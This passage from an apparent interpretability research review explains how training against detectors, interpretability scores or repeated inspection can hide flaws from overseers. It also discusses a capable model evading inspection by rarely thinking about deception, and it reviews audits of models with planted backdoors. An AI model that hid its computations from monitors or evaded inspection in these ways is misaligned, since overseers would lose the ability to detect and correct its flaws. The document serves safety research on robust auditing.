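Seeing how a model works can also make people worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) reported four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the formula, which used either two features or eight.

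People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they did understand it. But people who could see a formula were worse at correcting the model when it predicted much too high a price for apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

On ordinary apartments, people followed the visible formula no more closely than the hidden one, so the difference doesn't seem to come from transparency making them trust the model more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail distracted people from what was odd about the unusual apartments. When the researchers pointed out those apartments, the difference nearly disappeared. People who saw a formula also did better in an experiment where everyone made their own estimate before seeing the model.

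The participants were members of the public judging single predictions, and the formula they saw was correct, so the study doesn't test a false sense of understanding. It does show that a readable model doesn't automatically make its users better at finding faults. It also suggests an easy precaution for inspectors, writing down how a sound model should behave before they look inside one.

### When a readable form becomes a detector

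Built-in interpretability keeps its advantage only while training ignores what people find when they read the model. There are several ways to lose it.

Suppose a developer uses labelled examples to train a unit in a language model to represent the concept "misleads the user", then penalises the unit for being active. The loss has the same form as Wehner and Fritz's, with a concept unit in place of the probe. Training can then hide the information in other units instead of making the model less misleading. Wider concept units leave more room for this. Gao, Meng and colleagues describe *concept embedding models*, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. The list can express finer shades of a concept, but it could also carry more information that the label doesn't cover.

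Training to raise a readability score, such as the share of weights that pass Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test, could also succeed without changing what the network does. Suppose one weight reduces the loss by 0.0006 nats where its rule applies and by 0.0004 elsewhere. It scores 0.6, below the pass mark of 0.75. Training could spread the other 0.0004 over 800 weights that already fail the test, at 0.0000005 nats each, which is below the noise level. The first weight would then score 1.

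A reward based on an interpretability score pushes every computation that is hard to describe, harmful or not, towards places the score doesn't measure. A detector penalty does this selectively, to the computations the developer is worried about.

### Retraining until the inspection finds nothing

A developer can also turn an inspection into a detector without putting any score in the loss, by inspecting the model, retraining it if something looks wrong, and repeating this until nothing does.

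Suppose a developer has trained 1,000 models with sparse weights, of which 100 are flawed. People inspect each model's circuits and find 80 of the flawed models, with no false alarms. If the developer discards those 80, 920 models remain, of which 20, or 2.2%, are flawed. Training replacements from scratch and inspecting them the same way doesn't change this percentage, however often the developer does it, if each run is independent of the last.

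Suppose the developer retrains the 80 models instead. Each round of retraining repairs half of the flaws the inspectors found, changes a tenth of them into a form the inspectors miss, and leaves the rest visible.

| Rounds of retraining | Flaws the inspectors find | Flaws they miss | Flaws repaired | Share of remaining flaws they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 32 | 28 | 40 | 47% |
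| 2 | 13 | 31 | 56 | 71% |
| Many | 0 | 33 | 67 | 100% |

In the end all 1,000 models pass and 33 are flawed, which is much better than the original 100. But the inspection, which used to miss one flaw in five, now misses every flaw that is left. The developer sees only increasingly clean reports. Someone who treated three inspections as independent would calculate that 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the flaws had escaped, which is about one model in the thousand.

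The result depends on how often retraining repairs a flaw and how often it hides one. If each round repairs a share *r* of the visible flaws and hides a share *h*, the number left at the end is

$$20 + 80\,\frac{h}{r+h}$$

If retraining hides flaws as often as it repairs them, 60 flawed models remain, and if it only hides them, all 100 remain. Retraining may hide a smaller share of flaws here than a penalty would because, as with a reward, no gradient runs through the inspectors. But nobody seems to have measured how often retraining hides or repairs flaws in a model with built-in interpretability.

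This developer needs a tool for reading models that is *robust to training*, a term that Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, introduced in 2022. Such a tool stays accurate even when developers train on its output. Suppose the tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and the developer trains the model until the tool shows that it doesn't. If the tool is robust, the model has really stopped caring.

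Hubinger distinguishes this from training a model so that the tools work on it in the first place, which is the aim of a limit on weights. A network can therefore be very readable even if inspecting it is not robust to training. In the formula, robustness means that *h* is zero.

Even then, the 20 flaws that the inspectors missed at the start would remain. To find them, the inspectors would have to establish that no such flaw exists anywhere in the model. Hubinger calls this *worst-case transparency* and contrasts it with understanding a chosen part well, as Gao and colleagues did with the string-closing circuit. When he wrote, he saw essentially no progress on robustness, even for chosen parts. He thought the best route was to understand why training makes each change, so that people could tell whether it made the model clearer or exploited a weakness in the tool. A commenter doubted that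 this would help much and expected robust tools to need a fundamentally different approach.

One of his suggestions would test for the problem directly. Some attention heads copy earlier tokens, and an existing measure tends to identify them. Researchers could train a small model until all its heads look like copying heads by this measure, then check whether the heads had learned to do other work.

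Hubinger also considers a harder case, in which a capable model tries to evade inspection. The argument from indifference doesn't cover this case, because it concerns only what training would push a model to hide. Such a model might be able to evade the tools without knowing how they work, by thinking about deception very rarely.

### Tests with planted behaviour

The most direct way to test how well an inspection works is to plant a known behaviour in some models but not others, then ask people who don't know which is which to find it.

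Researchers already do this with ordinary language models. *AuditBench* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), the auditor is itself a language model. It reads another model's answers to a series of questions and is told only that someone may have planted one specific behaviour. It must describe that behaviour in its own words, without a list of candidates. Its instructions allow it to answer that there is none, but also tell it to name the most likely behaviour even when the evidence is weak. That is sensible for comparing descriptions, but it would encourage false alarms if the aim were to confirm that models have no planted behaviour.

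A limited search found no study in which blind inspectors looked for a planted behaviour in an intrinsically interpretable model. The closest is *CAT* (2024), which planted backdoors in concept bottleneck models that classify images. The trigger was a particular pattern of changes to the concept scores.

The researchers showed three computer vision experts the concepts for 60 bird images and told them that half contained the trigger. The experts classified 52%, 48% and 48% of the cases correctly, which is no better than guessing. The first expert's F1 score was fairly high, at 0.674, only because they marked 59 of the 60 cases as altered. The other two marked 17 and 3.

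Together, the experts passed 50 of 90 clean cases and 51 of 90 altered ones, so the evidential value of a pass was 0.98. One expert complained that there were too many concepts to keep track of and that many of the original labels were wrong, which would make a few deliberate changes hard to spot.

However, this result provides little evidence about inspecting a model, because the experts judged the concept scores of individual images and never examined the network that turns those scores into an answer. Someone who could see that network might notice that an odd combination of concepts always led to the same species. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) report a related weakness in image classifiers that explain their answers by pointing to similar examples. A simple backdoor could show up in the explanation, but a disguised one might not.

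The missing experiment would compare sparse and dense models of equal ability. Suppose there were 40 of each, half with a planted behaviour, and inspectors passed 18 of the 20 sound models in each group. If they also passed 12 of the 20 flawed dense models but only 6 of the 20 flawed sparse ones, a pass would have an evidential value of 1.5 for dense models (90% / 60%) and 3 for sparse ones (90% / 30%). The difference between 12 and 6 is only about two standard errors, so a convincing study would need more models.

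The same experiment could measure several quantities that had to be assumed in this comparison. Asking the inspectors how sure they are would show whether readable models make people overconfident. Planting some behaviours in one training text in a hundred and others in one in a million would show how much rarity matters. Retraining the models whose planted behaviour the inspectors found, then inspecting them again, would show what share of flaws retraining repairs and what share it hides. The planted behaviour could be harmless, such as closing a list with the wrong bracket after a certain comment, because a limit on weights affects it in the same way as any other function of the same frequency and complexity. Existing sparse models could probably learn it.
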